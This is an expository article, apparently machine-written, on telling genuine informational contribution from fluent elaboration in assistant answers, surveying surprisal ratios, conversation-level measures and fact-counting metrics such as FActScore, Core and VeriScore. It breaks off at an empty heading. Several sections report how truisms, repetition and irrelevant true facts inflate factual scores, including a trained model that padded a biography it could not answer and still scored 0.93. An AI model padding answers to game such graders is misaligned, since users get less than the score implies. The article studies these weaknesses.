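# Distinguishing genuine informational contribution from fluent elaboration in assistant responses

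## What it means for a response to add information

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers requests in prose. It runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further by its developers to respond to people. These systems nearly always write fluently, meaning that their text is well formed and easy to read, so a reader can infer little from fluency about whether an answer contains anything useful. A reply that only restates the question in better prose can be as long and polished as one that supplies the fact that settles it.

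Contribution is content in a response that is correct, relevant and new to the user. Elaboration is text that expands, rewords or decorates content without adding a correct new claim. Restatement is elaboration that repeats the user's own content in other words. Padding is extra words that leave a text's content unchanged. Experimenters often add it to see whether readers or grading programs react.

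To measure how much information a response adds, a grader splits it into atomic claims, each small enough to be true or false by itself, and counts only those that are new to the user, correct, relevant to the request, and not already made in the response. Without the correctness test, fabricated claims would count as new information. The relevance and repetition tests keep an assistant from raising its score by adding unrelated facts or rewording a fact it has already given.

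### Eight claims about a pot of beans

Suppose a user writes: "I have moved to a town 2,000 metres above sea level. My dried beans take far longer to cook than they used to. How can I speed them up?" Suppose also that the assistant's reply makes eight claims.

| Claim in the reply | Sorted as |
|---|---|
| You now live well above sea level. | Restated |
| Your beans have taken longer to cook since the move. | Restated |
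| Cooking times depend on many things. | Trivially true |
| At your altitude water boils at about 93 °C, not 100 °C. | New and correct |
| A pressure cooker lets the water get hotter, so the beans cook sooner. | New and correct |
| Soaking the beans overnight shortens the cooking. | New and correct |
| Turning up the flame under a pot that already boils makes the water hotter. | New and false |
| Beans that have stood in water all night need less time on the stove. | Repeated |

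Three of the eight claims add information. A strict grader might also exclude the boiling point, since the user asked how to speed up the beans, not why they are slow. It counts here because it explains why the pressure cooker works.

Factual precision, by contrast, is the share of a text's atomic claims that a source supports. With the user's message and a good cookery reference as the source, seven of the reply's eight claims are supported, a score of 88%. Both figures are correct. The restatements, the truism and the repetition count fully toward factual precision because they are all true.

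Scoring the response three out of eight also counts the false claim as filler, although it could lead the user to waste gas. A grader who wants errors to score worse than filler has to subtract something for them, and how much is a matter of judgement.

### New compared with what

The count of three uses the prompt, the message the user has just sent, as its baseline. It also excludes the truism that cooking times depend on many things, on the assumption that any adult knows this. The prompt didn't state the truism, so a program that compared only the reply with the prompt would count it as new and get four.

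Now suppose the assistant had recommended an overnight soak ten minutes earlier. The soaking claim is then not new to the conversation, and the count falls to two. Suppose also that the user teaches physics and has long known that water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain. The boiling point claim is not new to her either, which leaves only the pressure cooker. She knows how one works but had not thought of using one for beans, so whether her count is one or zero depends on whether a timely reminder counts as new information.

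The conversation is the easiest of these baselines to study at scale because its whole record can be searched. *Interaction Theater* (2026), a study of AI agents commenting on posts, covers 20,000 posts with at least five comments each. By the fifteenth comment on a post, only 32.3% of the words in a new comment had not appeared before, and by the thirtieth, only 9.7%. The study concludes that about two-thirds of the fifteenth comment's content is old. This is a loose inference from vocabulary, since people discussing one topic reuse its words even when they disagree, and old words can make a new claim. A second measure, based on how well each comment compresses given the earlier ones, fell similarly.

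A language model used as a grader also has to be told which baseline to use. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026), models rated how much information candidate hypotheses would add. One model gave candidates that closely resembled something already confirmed an average rating of 0.257 when prompted to consider repetition, but 0.887 under a neutral prompt, although it had the interaction history both times. Another model gave such candidates more than 0.95 under either prompt.

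The most important baseline is what the user already knows, and nobody can look it up. Linguists have long disagreed about how to describe it. The psychologists Clark and Haviland (1977), in *Comprehension and the Given-New Contract*, define given information as what the speaker believes the listener already knows and accepts as true, and new information as what the speaker believes the listener does not yet know. The linguist Wallace Chafe (1976), in *Givenness, Contrastiveness, Definiteness, Subjects and Topics*, had objected to that kind of definition a year earlier. Someone who says "I saw your father yesterday" hardly supposes that the listener has never heard of the father. The father is new because the listener was not thinking about him. On Chafe's definition, the pressure cooker is new to the physics teacher, and even the advice about soaking could become new again, since old ideas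 leave a person's mind as others come in. Chafe relied almost entirely on introspection and was explaining how speakers stress nouns, not what makes an answer valuable, but his distinction is still the one needed for the teacher's case. Ellen Prince's later scheme, as described by Kruijff-Korbayová (2007) in *Information Structure*, separates the two baselines by asking whether a thing is new to the discourse and whether it is new to the hearer. Prince calls something "unused" if the hearer knows it but nobody has mentioned it yet, which describes the pressure cooker well.

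The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined novelty precisely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* supplement explains. In his account, *C* is the set of possible worlds that fit what the speakers jointly take for granted, and *p* is the set of worlds in which a claim is true. The claim should be true in some of the worlds in *C* but not all of them. If the listener accepts it, the worlds where it is false are removed, leaving *C* ∩ *p*. Restatements, repetitions and truisms leave *C* unchanged, and to assert one is, in Stalnaker's words, "to attempt to do something that is already done". The false claim about the flame does shrink *C*, but it removes the actual world, so correctness needs a separate test.

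In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) turned the same concerns into advice for speakers. Under Grice's maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more informative than that. A mechanic who needs four screws expects four, not two or six. Grice had doubts about the second part of the maxim, since too much information might merely waste time, and a demand for relevance might rule it out anyway. But excess information can also raise side issues, or mislead hearers who assume it must have some point. Grice's other maxims roughly match the remaining tests: say what is true and what you have evidence for, be relevant, and be brief. Grice observed that long-windedness earns milder criticism than saying what one believes to be false.

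### What elaboration is good for

Some restatement is useful in ways that a count of new claims misses. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) argues that people in conversation look for evidence that others have understood them, rather than simply assuming it. Repeating or rephrasing what someone said provides that evidence. When British telephone operators read out a number, callers repeated it back more than 70% of the time. An assistant that opens with "You want the rows sorted by date, newest first" gives the user the same chance to catch a misreading before it causes problems.

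The same chapter also suggests limits to this defence. A fitting next turn is already good evidence of understanding, so an assistant can show that it understood a question by answering it, without a preamble. Typed text also stays on the screen for the user to reread, unlike speech. Restating a request therefore seems most worthwhile when the request was ambiguous or when a long piece of work depends on it.

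Repetition may also help learners. Operators split long numbers into short groups because people can hold only so much in immediate memory, and Clark and Brennan imagine a father who keeps checking that his five-year-old understands a game well after the boy thinks he does. But their evidence is about whether people take down a number correctly, not how much they learn.

A more basic reason why no good answer consists only of new claims is that listeners need something familiar to attach them to. On Clark and Haviland's account, a listener who hears "It was Percival who piqued the professor" splits the sentence into a given part (someone piqued the professor) and a new part (it was Percival), searches memory for the given part, and attaches the new part there. If the search finds nothing, the listener has to infer or invent a link, which takes extra effort. A reply with nothing familiar in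 it would require that effort from the user at every sentence. Inferred links also make it harder to count the new claims in a reply. From "John is a Democrat. Bill is honest too", a listener gathers that the speaker thinks Democrats are honest, a claim that appears in neither sentence.

It is hardest to tell whether a response adds information when the user's thought is half-formed. Suppose someone writes three rambling paragraphs about a job offer, and the assistant answers, "You like the work and you distrust the manager." The reply adds no facts, but it may still be very useful, or it may just be a neat sentence that feels like an insight. The user could be equally pleased either way, so we cannot tell which it was from their satisfaction alone.

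### Terms for measuring and training

Researchers can sort eight claims by hand, but for thousands of responses they need a measure that a program can compute. Information theory offers two. One is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a text, −log *p*, measured in bits if the base is two. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Typing errors and made-up dates are also improbable, so high surprisal doesn't indicate that a text is true.

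Mutual information is how much knowing one text reduces uncertainty about another. It is written *I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*), where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) applies the idea to arguments, measuring how much the premises reveal about the claim they support. The information per premise was 0.73 in arguments with two premises, 0.57 with three and 0.48 with four, so four premises gave only about 30% more information in total than two. A response can also be compared with an independent reference, which is a text on the same task by someone who has not seen the response.

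Text can have high "information density" without being informative. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) defines the term as the ratio of content words to function words such as "the" and "of", so nonsense made up mostly of content words would score high. The paper warns against reading the ratio as a direct measure of accuracy or informativeness.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a response or choose between two. These judges can have a length bias, a tendency to score a longer response higher when the content is equal. The bias varies by model. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges favoured answers lengthened with filler, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter version. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored padded answers higher, while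 all five of the 2026 models they tested scored them lower. Padding the better of two answers led the newer models to choose the worse one often enough that the researchers called this a bias too.

Preference training trains a model to give responses that people, or models of people, prefer. Typically, people see two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and this is repeated many thousands of times. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability.

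A reward model learns from those comparisons to score any response, and training then maximises that score. In the most common version, the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The formula has no term for the reason behind a choice, so preferring a response for a new fact affects the scores in the same way as preferring it for graceful prose.

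Processing fluency is the feeling of ease a reader gets from good prose, whatever its content. Overtrust is when a reader has more confidence in an answer than its accuracy warrants.

The bean example leaves open four questions that only evidence can answer. Can anyone measure how much a response contributes without sorting every claim by hand? Do readers mistake fluency for insight? Do they trust fluent answers too much? Does preference training reward a model for elaborating when it has nothing to add?

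## Dividing a text's information between the user and the model

A language model can assign a probability to any text, so one easy way to measure contribution is to use those probabilities without examining the text's claims. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) does this for writing that people produce with AI help. It measures how much of a text comes from the person, which matters to universities marking essays and to copyright offices deciding who wrote a poem. The rest comes from the model, so the same calculation also gives the model's share.

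### How the ratio works

Call the user's input *x* and the finished text *y*. The model first scores the text alone, as if nobody had asked for it. It goes through the text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and works out how probable each token is after the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives *p*(*y*), and the surprisal of the whole text is *I*(*y*) = −log *p*(*y*). The model then scores the text again with the user's input in front of it, which gives *I*(*y*|*x*) = −log *p*(*y*|*x*). The user's share is the fraction of the surprisal that the input removes:

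φ = (*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y*|*x*)) / *I*(*y*)

Suppose a text has a surprisal of 400 bits without the user's input and 100 bits with it. The input accounts for 300 of the 400 bits, so the user's share is 75% and the model's is 25%. Xie and colleagues call this 300-bit difference mutual information, although that term usually refers to an average over many pairs of texts and this is the value for a single pair. The difference can be negative if the input makes the text less likely.

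The ratio is the same whether the remaining 100 bits are a fact that the user never mentioned or the model's choice between "begin" and "start", repeated over a few dozen sentences.

Xie and colleagues tested the measure on texts where it was clear who had contributed more. They took 2,000 items from each of four domains (paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems) and shortened each one in steps. News articles averaged 533 words, their summaries 78, their titles nine and their subjects four. Language models then polished the full text, or wrote a new one from the summary, the title or the subject. For poems, the shortest input was the title. The user's share fell with each step in all four domains. It also fell when the researchers asked for longer texts from the same title, as expected if the same input has to account for more output. Asking for a formal, informal or story-telling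 style made little difference.

Three annotators looked at 1,500 pairs of texts and chose the text in each pair with more human contribution. Their majority choice matched the measure in 95.93% of pairs. But the researchers had included only pairs with a measured gap of more than 0.1, which left out the hardest comparisons, and most of the disagreements came from pairs with a gap under 0.2. If half the pairs in ordinary use had smaller gaps than the study allowed, and people agreed with the measure on 60% of those, overall agreement would be about 78%. The instructions also gave annotators the measure's own definition of human contribution, which is the information in the input relative to the total information in the output. They might have chosen differently if they had used their own definitions.

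### The capital of Australia

The ratio gives an odd result for a plain factual question. Suppose a user asks, "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model replies, "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The model assigns this reply a high probability given the question, so the reply's surprisal, *I*(*y*|*x*), is close to zero and the ratio is close to 1. This attributes nearly all of the reply's information to the user, even though she had to ask for the fact it contains.

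The table compares that reply with two worse ones. The numbers are illustrative and based on the assumptions that "The capital of Australia is" takes 30 bits to encode without the question and 0 bits with it, and that the model then gives "Sydney" a probability of about 1 in 1,000, or 10 bits. The third reply is eight random letters at 4.7 bits each.

| Reply | Surprisal alone | Surprisal given the question | User's share | Model's share |
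|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | 30 bits | 0 bits | 100% | 0% |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney. | 40 bits | 10 bits | 75% | 25% |
| Eight random letters | 38 bits | 38 bits | 0% | 100% |

The model's share is larger for the wrong answer than for the right one, and largest for gibberish. Xie and colleagues found the same tendency in real text. The user's share fell when they raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, and they point out that the user's share would reach zero at an infinite temperature. That is the right result for deciding authorship, since the user isn't the author of noise. But the model's share does not measure how much information the model has given the user.

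The right answer scores so badly because *I*(*y*|*x*) depends on everything the model learned in training as well as on the question. The question only determines which of the facts it learned the model writes down, and the user doesn't have those facts. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the capital is Sydney, and a 25% chance each for Melbourne and Canberra. The word "Canberra" then gives her 2 bits, but it gives only about 0.01 bits to a model that already assigns it 99% probability. To measure her 2 bits, a researcher would have to find out what she believed beforehand.

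The reply about the beans has the same problem. "You now live well above sea level" is easy to predict from the user's message because it repeats the message. The advice to use a pressure cooker is also easy to predict, at least for a model with knowledge of cooking. The ratio therefore counts both as the user's information, although the advice may be the most useful sentence in the reply.

Xie and colleagues offer another version for texts whose prompt is missing. It estimates the smallest share of the information that a human must have supplied, assuming that a model's own writing never averages more than a certain surprisal per token, *c*. For a text of *N* tokens, the estimate is 1 − *cN*/*I*(*y*), with *c* at about 0.55 for the model Llama 3. Since *I*(*y*)/*N* is the text's average surprisal per token, the result depends on no other property of the text. Random letters have a very high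 average, so this version attributes nearly all of the string to the human, whereas the first version attributed all of it to the model. This version detects AI writing well, ranking a human text above an AI text between 96% and 99% of the time on four benchmarks, but a text can be hard for a model to predict and still tell its reader nothing.

Text that a model finds improbable may therefore be false or already known to the user. If a model wrongly gave Sydney a probability near 1, that answer would have almost no surprisal, and the mistake would be attributed to the user. Xie and colleagues also warn against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality.

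### Measuring each turn of a conversation

Gorle, Yadav and Weissman (2025), in *Quantifying Information Gain and Redundancy in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, apply information theory to chats. Their Information Gain per Turn is the new information, in bits, that a model's response contributes at each turn. Their Token Waste Ratio is the fraction of a response that is redundant given the conversation so far. If *h* stands for that history, the most direct way to write the two definitions in the notation above is

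gain = *I*(*y*|*h*), waste = (*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y*|*h*)) / *I*(*y*)

Written this way, the waste ratio is the human-contribution ratio with the history in place of the user's input. Xie and colleagues would credit the predictable part of a text to the user, while Gorle and colleagues would count it against the model. Each approach makes sense in its own setting. Someone who asks for a polished draft wants most of the result to follow from what she wrote, but by the tenth turn of a chat she has already read whatever follows from the first nine. But the Canberra problem remains, because an answer the model can predict from the question would count as waste even if the user had never heard it.

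Gorle and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The gain per turn shrank as a conversation went on without fresh information. When the questions were unrelated, the gain was no lower than when the same questions were asked with no history, so the length of the conversation alone was not enough to cause the decline. The waste ratio rose under deterministic decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token. It is hard to conclude from this that the answers were less informative, because more random decoding makes any text less predictable, whether or not it adds facts.

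A measure that also checks facts gives firmer evidence that long conversations dilute answers. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) counts how many tokens a model uses per correct fact. GPT-4o, for example, used 226 when it answered a question in a single turn. In multi-turn conversations, 12 of the 13 models used more tokens per correct fact than in a single turn, and the increase was statistically significant for 11. Tokens per false fact also rose significantly for ten models, so these models were using more words per checkable claim, whether or not the claim was correct.

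Some of these extra words seem avoidable, at least when models work as agents on multi-step tasks. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) audited agents' output and classed roughly 18% of the tokens as waste. On several benchmarks, models with less waste succeeded more often.

### Semantic progress

*Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing, 2026) aims to measure meaning instead of the probability of particular words. It defines semantic progress as the build-up of new, relevant and non-redundant information over a conversation. It starts from a set of possible worlds, similar to Stalnaker's. If *M* worlds are possible before a turn and *M*′ after it, the gain is log(*M*/*M*′). In a game of guessing one city out of 100, an answer that leaves 25 cities provides 2 bits, and an answer that repeats an earlier one provides none.

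Nobody can list the possible worlds for a question about beans, so He and colleagues represent uncertainty geometrically instead. Their method uses an embedding model, which turns text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The method embeds each sentence of an answer separately. It represents uncertainty as a cloud that is initially equally wide in every direction. Each sentence narrows the cloud along the direction of its own vector, and narrows it more if the sentence is close in meaning to the question. The gain is the logarithm of the factor by which the cloud has shrunk.

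In symbols, **z** is the sentence's vector and *w* is its relevance, the cosine of the angle between the sentence and the question (or zero if that is negative). **J** is the precision matrix, which grows as the cloud narrows, and σ² is a constant for noise. One sentence has this effect:

**J**′ = **J** + (*w*/σ²) **zz**ᵀ

gain = ½ log(det **J**′ / det **J**)

With the default settings, **J** starts as the identity matrix and σ² is 0.25. A sentence whose vector has length 1 and whose relevance is 0.5 then gains ½ log 3, or 0.55 in natural logarithms. If the assistant repeats the sentence word for word, the second copy gains 0.26 and the third 0.17. A sentence of the same relevance that points in an entirely new direction gains the full 0.55. Each repetition therefore adds less than the last but always adds something, and no sentence can lower the score.

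He et al. use the transcript as the baseline, conditioning on what the user has asked and what the assistant has already answered. They acknowledge that the user may know things the transcript doesn't show. But the formula uses the question only to set the relevance weights, and doesn't shrink the cloud to account for information the question already contains. On a first turn, the measure can therefore reward restating the question more than adding new information. An opening sentence that restates the question has a relevance close to 1 and a gain of ½ log 5, or 0.80, while a new fact with a relevance of 0.5 has a gain of only 0.55.

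The paper's padding experiments would not have caught this, because they repeated sentences from the answer rather than the question. He and colleagues took 100 answers and added padding up to twice as long as the answer. With one small embedding model, irrelevant padding raised the score by 0.03 on average and repeated sentences by 0.11. New relevant material raised it by 5.70, roughly doubling it. The formula alone would give more than 0.11 for that much word-for-word repetition, so presumably some other step discarded duplicates. Even so, the large gap between padding and new material shows that length alone doesn't drive the score.

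The measure also predicts which of two conversations people prefer. It agreed with human votes in 84.03% of cases on MT-Bench and 65.80% on Chatbot Arena, and with AI-generated scores in 71.64% of cases on UltraFeedback. The best of six LLM judges reached 81.93%, 66.42% and 71.43%. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because they scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10 and ties counted as wrong. Some of the measure's agreement may also reflect a preference for longer answers, since an extra sentence can never lower the score. The main comparison doesn't include a baseline that picks the longer conversation.

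He and colleagues say that a higher score does not imply correctness, and they tested how often true statements outscore false ones. They wrote pairs of statements that differed only in one entity, such as a country's true capital or a false one. At the default relevance setting, the true version scored higher in about 66% of pairs. Other settings raised that to 93%, and a larger embedding model came close to 100% with many of the settings. True versions probably score higher because "Berlin", for example, is more closely associated with "Germany" than most other cities are. A wrong answer that is also strongly associated with the country, such as Sydney for Australia, would presumably be harder to catch.

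### Information density and "slop"

"Slop" is a popular term for low-quality writing that seems to come from AI. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people, including writers, linguists and philosophers, what makes a text slop. Nine mentioned relevance, seven factual errors, seven repetition and five low information density, meaning little substance for the length.

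The researchers chose two automatic measures of density, token entropy and propositional idea density. Token entropy uses a model's probabilities to measure how unpredictable the words are. To calculate idea density, which comes from psychology, a program labels each word's part of speech, counts the words that usually express a proposition (mainly verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions), and divides by the total number of words. Token entropy has the weakness of all surprisal measures. Idea density can't detect a factual error that leaves the grammar unchanged. For example, changing "Canberra" to "Sydney" swaps one noun for another, so the idea density stays the same.

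Three professional copy-editors then marked problems in news articles and in short answers to search queries. The more marks a text had for low density, the more likely an editor was to call it slop, and density was among the strongest predictors, just behind relevance. These results use the editors' own marks, not the automatic measures. The editors' agreement about density was moderate on one statistic (0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and weak on another (0.17). They hardly agreed on whether a whole text was slop, with scores between −0.12 and 0.21 across both statistics.

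The automatic measures matched the editors' judgments poorly. Shaib and colleagues fitted simple statistical models to predict the slop label, and features of sentence structure alone did better than the set that included the density measures. Even those features scored only 0.64 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. LLM judges given the editors' guide did no better. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labeled between 3% and 8% of texts as slop, while the editors labeled about 35%, and the models' agreement with the editors was close to zero. This is partly because the editors disagreed with each other, which limits how closely any judge can agree with them. The models are also at least a year old.

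The editors objected to different things in different kinds of text. In news articles, low density and irrelevance both predicted the slop label. In the answers to search queries, which averaged 55 words, neither did, and the strongest predictors were factual errors and poor structure.

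## Counting correct facts, and how truisms and repetition inflate the count

Scoring answers by surprisal can rank a wrong capital city above the right one. Checking facts avoids this error, so the usual way to grade long answers is to automate fact-checking.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that researchers now call decompose-then-verify. A language model first splits a response into atomic claims. For each claim, a program retrieves passages from a trusted source, and a model checks whether they support it. If the source supports *S* of the response's *T* claims, the response's factual precision is *P* = *S*/*T*. A system's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't count.

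Min and colleagues asked three 2023 systems for biographies of 183 people and had human checkers compare the results with Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based Perplexity 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three systems became less accurate towards the end of a biography. Once a model has run out of facts it can state reliably, each further guess therefore lowers its score, while a safe statement would raise it.

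FActScore gives every claim equal weight, however obvious the claim is. Min and colleagues also acknowledged that it does not measure recall, meaning how many of the facts that belong in an answer appear in it.

### "Biden is a human"

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can inflate its factual precision with truisms, repetition, or both. For example, a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could write "Biden is a human" ten times and get a perfect score, because the source supports all ten claims.

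The researchers then trained Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2 to write biographies made up of truisms or repetition. For training data, they wrote a few examples by hand and had Mistral 7B produce more in the same style. Some consisted of truisms, such as that the actor Song Kang has a name and won't live forever. Others repeated one fact, such as by saying in twenty ways that the actor Emmett Skilton comes from New Zealand. GPT-2's truisms scored 82.2%, while Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 54.0%. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, at 35.4%, probably because a model needs a correct fact to repeat.

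Filler can also hide errors. In another test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, falsified each supported claim with a probability of one half, and then added sentences from the trained models. Fewer than ten repetitive sentences were enough to make the falsified biographies score higher than the originals.

### Choosing which claims to check

Their repair, Core, works between the splitting and the checking. It selects some of the claims, and only those go on to the fact-checker. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of claim *i*, and *x*ᵢ is 1 for a claim that Core keeps and 0 for one it drops, the selection rule is:

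maximise Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, with *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim *i* entails claim *j* or the reverse

One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A further condition limits how many of the kept claims may be splitting errors, meaning claims that the original sentence does not entail.

The weight measures how improbable a claim is, given statements that are true of almost anything in the domain. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues wrote nine of these "bleached" statements, including that the person exists, breathes and is famous. A model estimates the probability *p* of the claim given each bleached statement *h*, and the weight comes from whichever statement makes the claim most likely:

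*w* = min over *h* of −log *p*(claim | *h*)

If a bleached statement already entails a claim, the claim's weight is about zero. Core subtracts a small constant from every weight, so these claims end up with slightly negative weights and the rule drops them.

Suppose a biography of Marie Curie makes five claims. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Claim | True? | Probability given the bleached statements | Weight | Kept? |
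|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie existed. | Yes | 1 | 0 bits | No |
| She won a Nobel Prize. | Yes | 1 in 64 | 6 bits | No |
| She was a Nobel laureate. | Yes | 1 in 64 | 6 bits | No |
| She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. | Yes | 1 in 4,096 | 12 bits | Yes |
| She was born in Vienna. | No | 1 in 128 | 7 bits | Yes |

Before the repair, four of the five claims are correct, a score of 80%. Core can keep only one of the three Nobel claims, because the 1903 claim entails the other two and those two entail each other. It keeps the 1903 claim, which together with the birthplace gives 19 bits, compared with 13 for the birthplace and either vaguer Nobel claim. Of the two kept claims, only the one that Curie was born in Warsaw is true, so the score is 50%. Twenty more paraphrases of "She was a Nobel laureate" would raise the original score to 96% and leave Core's at 50%.

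The weights also keep a model from earning credit by hedging with a list of every possibility. If a model writes that a coin landed both heads and tails, a splitter can turn this into one true claim and one false one. The combined claim is so improbable that Core keeps it instead of the two separate claims, and because it is false, the text scores zero.

The table shows how the repair changed FActScore on the test biographies.

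| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, truisms | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, truisms | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Ordinary text again scored highest, here and in the five other combinations of scoring method and subject that Jiang and colleagues tried, but sometimes by a small margin. With a method that splits sentences more finely, ordinary biographies scored 48.3% and Mistral's truisms 43.6%. On geographical topics, truisms still scored 53.7%. One likely reason truisms can score this high is that Core's score is still a percentage of the claims it keeps. If a page of truisms includes one real fact, Core may keep only that claim and score the page 100%. Jiang and colleagues also judged Core by whether it ranked these texts sensibly, not by whether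 its scores matched human ratings.

### A target number of facts

A biography with one safe sentence also has perfect precision, so later measures added recall. SAFE, a method by Jerry Wei and colleagues, checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. They also made LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers. Their score, F1@K, sets a target of *K* correct facts and combines recall with precision:

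*R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1)

F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

A fixed *K* penalises short answers even when they fully answer the question. Suppose *K* is 20 and a user asks for the capital of Australia. "Canberra" is one correct claim, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.05 and its F1@K is 0.10. A rambling answer with 40 claims, half of them false, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.67. Adding 19 true facts about Australia to "Canberra" would raise its score to 1, the maximum.

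Researchers set *K* separately for each kind of task, so a set of one-line questions would have a low target. But questions of the same kind can need answers of very different lengths. *K* is also usually the median number of claims in the responses of the models under test, so if those models pad their answers, the target rises and a concise answer scores lower even though it hasn't changed. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, scored the same biographies from one model with different values of *K*. The biographies scored 0.442 with a target of 5 and 0.331 with a target of 29.

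Researchers still use the score. The main measure in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, is VeriScore, a version of F1@K that Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in *VERISCORE* (2024). VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning those that describe an event or state in the real world. Song and colleagues had found that SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" as a claim. From one remark about Longwood House, it extracted four claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. When three people compared lists of claims from the two methods, they preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

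Counting only verifiable claims excludes opinions and fiction, but not repetition or irrelevant facts. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore credited a biography twice for saying that its subject was a community leader, because a typing error made the second claim look different. They also examined a training reward built on VeriScore's counts. A model asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. The response scored 0.93 on the factual part of the reward, where the maximum is just under 1. Core would not necessarily catch this filler, because a fact about soil is hard to predict from "Diego Suarez exists". Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest an optional relevance check.

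Such filler is common. For each method that answered at length, between 36% and 46% of the biographies contained at least one true but irrelevant claim. It is less clear that training on the reward produces more of it, because Amatya and colleagues had the resources for only about a tenth of the original training, and the reward barely changed.

Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on other factual requests. Those drops are probably too large, because in a check against two human annotators, the filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

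### Listing the facts an answer should contain

Another way to measure recall is to list the facts that belong in an answer and see which are missing. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, take the list from a set of source texts. Their score is the number of relevant source facts that the answer covers, divided by the number it covers plus the number it misses. They tried three ways to find the missing facts:

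- split the answer and the sources into claims, and test pairs of claims for entailment;
- write questions about the texts, answer them from each text, and compare the answers;
- give a language model everything at once and ask what is missing.

The last method, which was also the simplest, agreed best with what the researchers knew about each answer, reaching 85% with the best judge model. The question-and-answer method reached 81% and depended less on the choice of judge. Testing pairs of claims did worst, probably because the judge saw each claim without its context.

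Repeating a fact doesn't raise this kind of score, since an answer either covers a source fact or doesn't. The score also doesn't penalize padding, so precision should be reported alongside it. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) report both in *Beyond Precision*. On LongFact, GPT-4o mini made about 38 claims per answer and covered 42.6% of the listed facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer but covered 44.4%, less than two percentage points more. The sources supported 38.6% of GPT-4o mini's claims and 28.6% of Gemini's.

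Jafari and colleagues also weight each listed fact by importance, which is fairer to short answers. A judge rates the fact's relevance and salience from 1 to 5, and the weight is the sum of the two ratings after each is rescaled to between 0 and 1. The result depends heavily on how strict the judge is about trivia. Suppose the list for the Canberra question has ten facts, and the judge gives Canberra two 5s and the other nine facts 1s. "Canberra" alone then has a weighted recall of 100%, compared with 10% unweighted. If the judge gives the other facts 2s instead, the weighted recall falls to 31%.

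Other work from 2026 changes what counts as a fact. *TriQua* (2026) attaches qualifiers to each claim so that it keeps its context. In its tests, an older method that reduces claims to strict three-part statements did well on biographies but much worse on LongFact's abstract topics. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues against flat lists of yes-or-no checks because they can't represent order or grouping. For example, a recipe whose steps are all correct could pass every check even if two of them were swapped.

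### Can a program count facts reliably?

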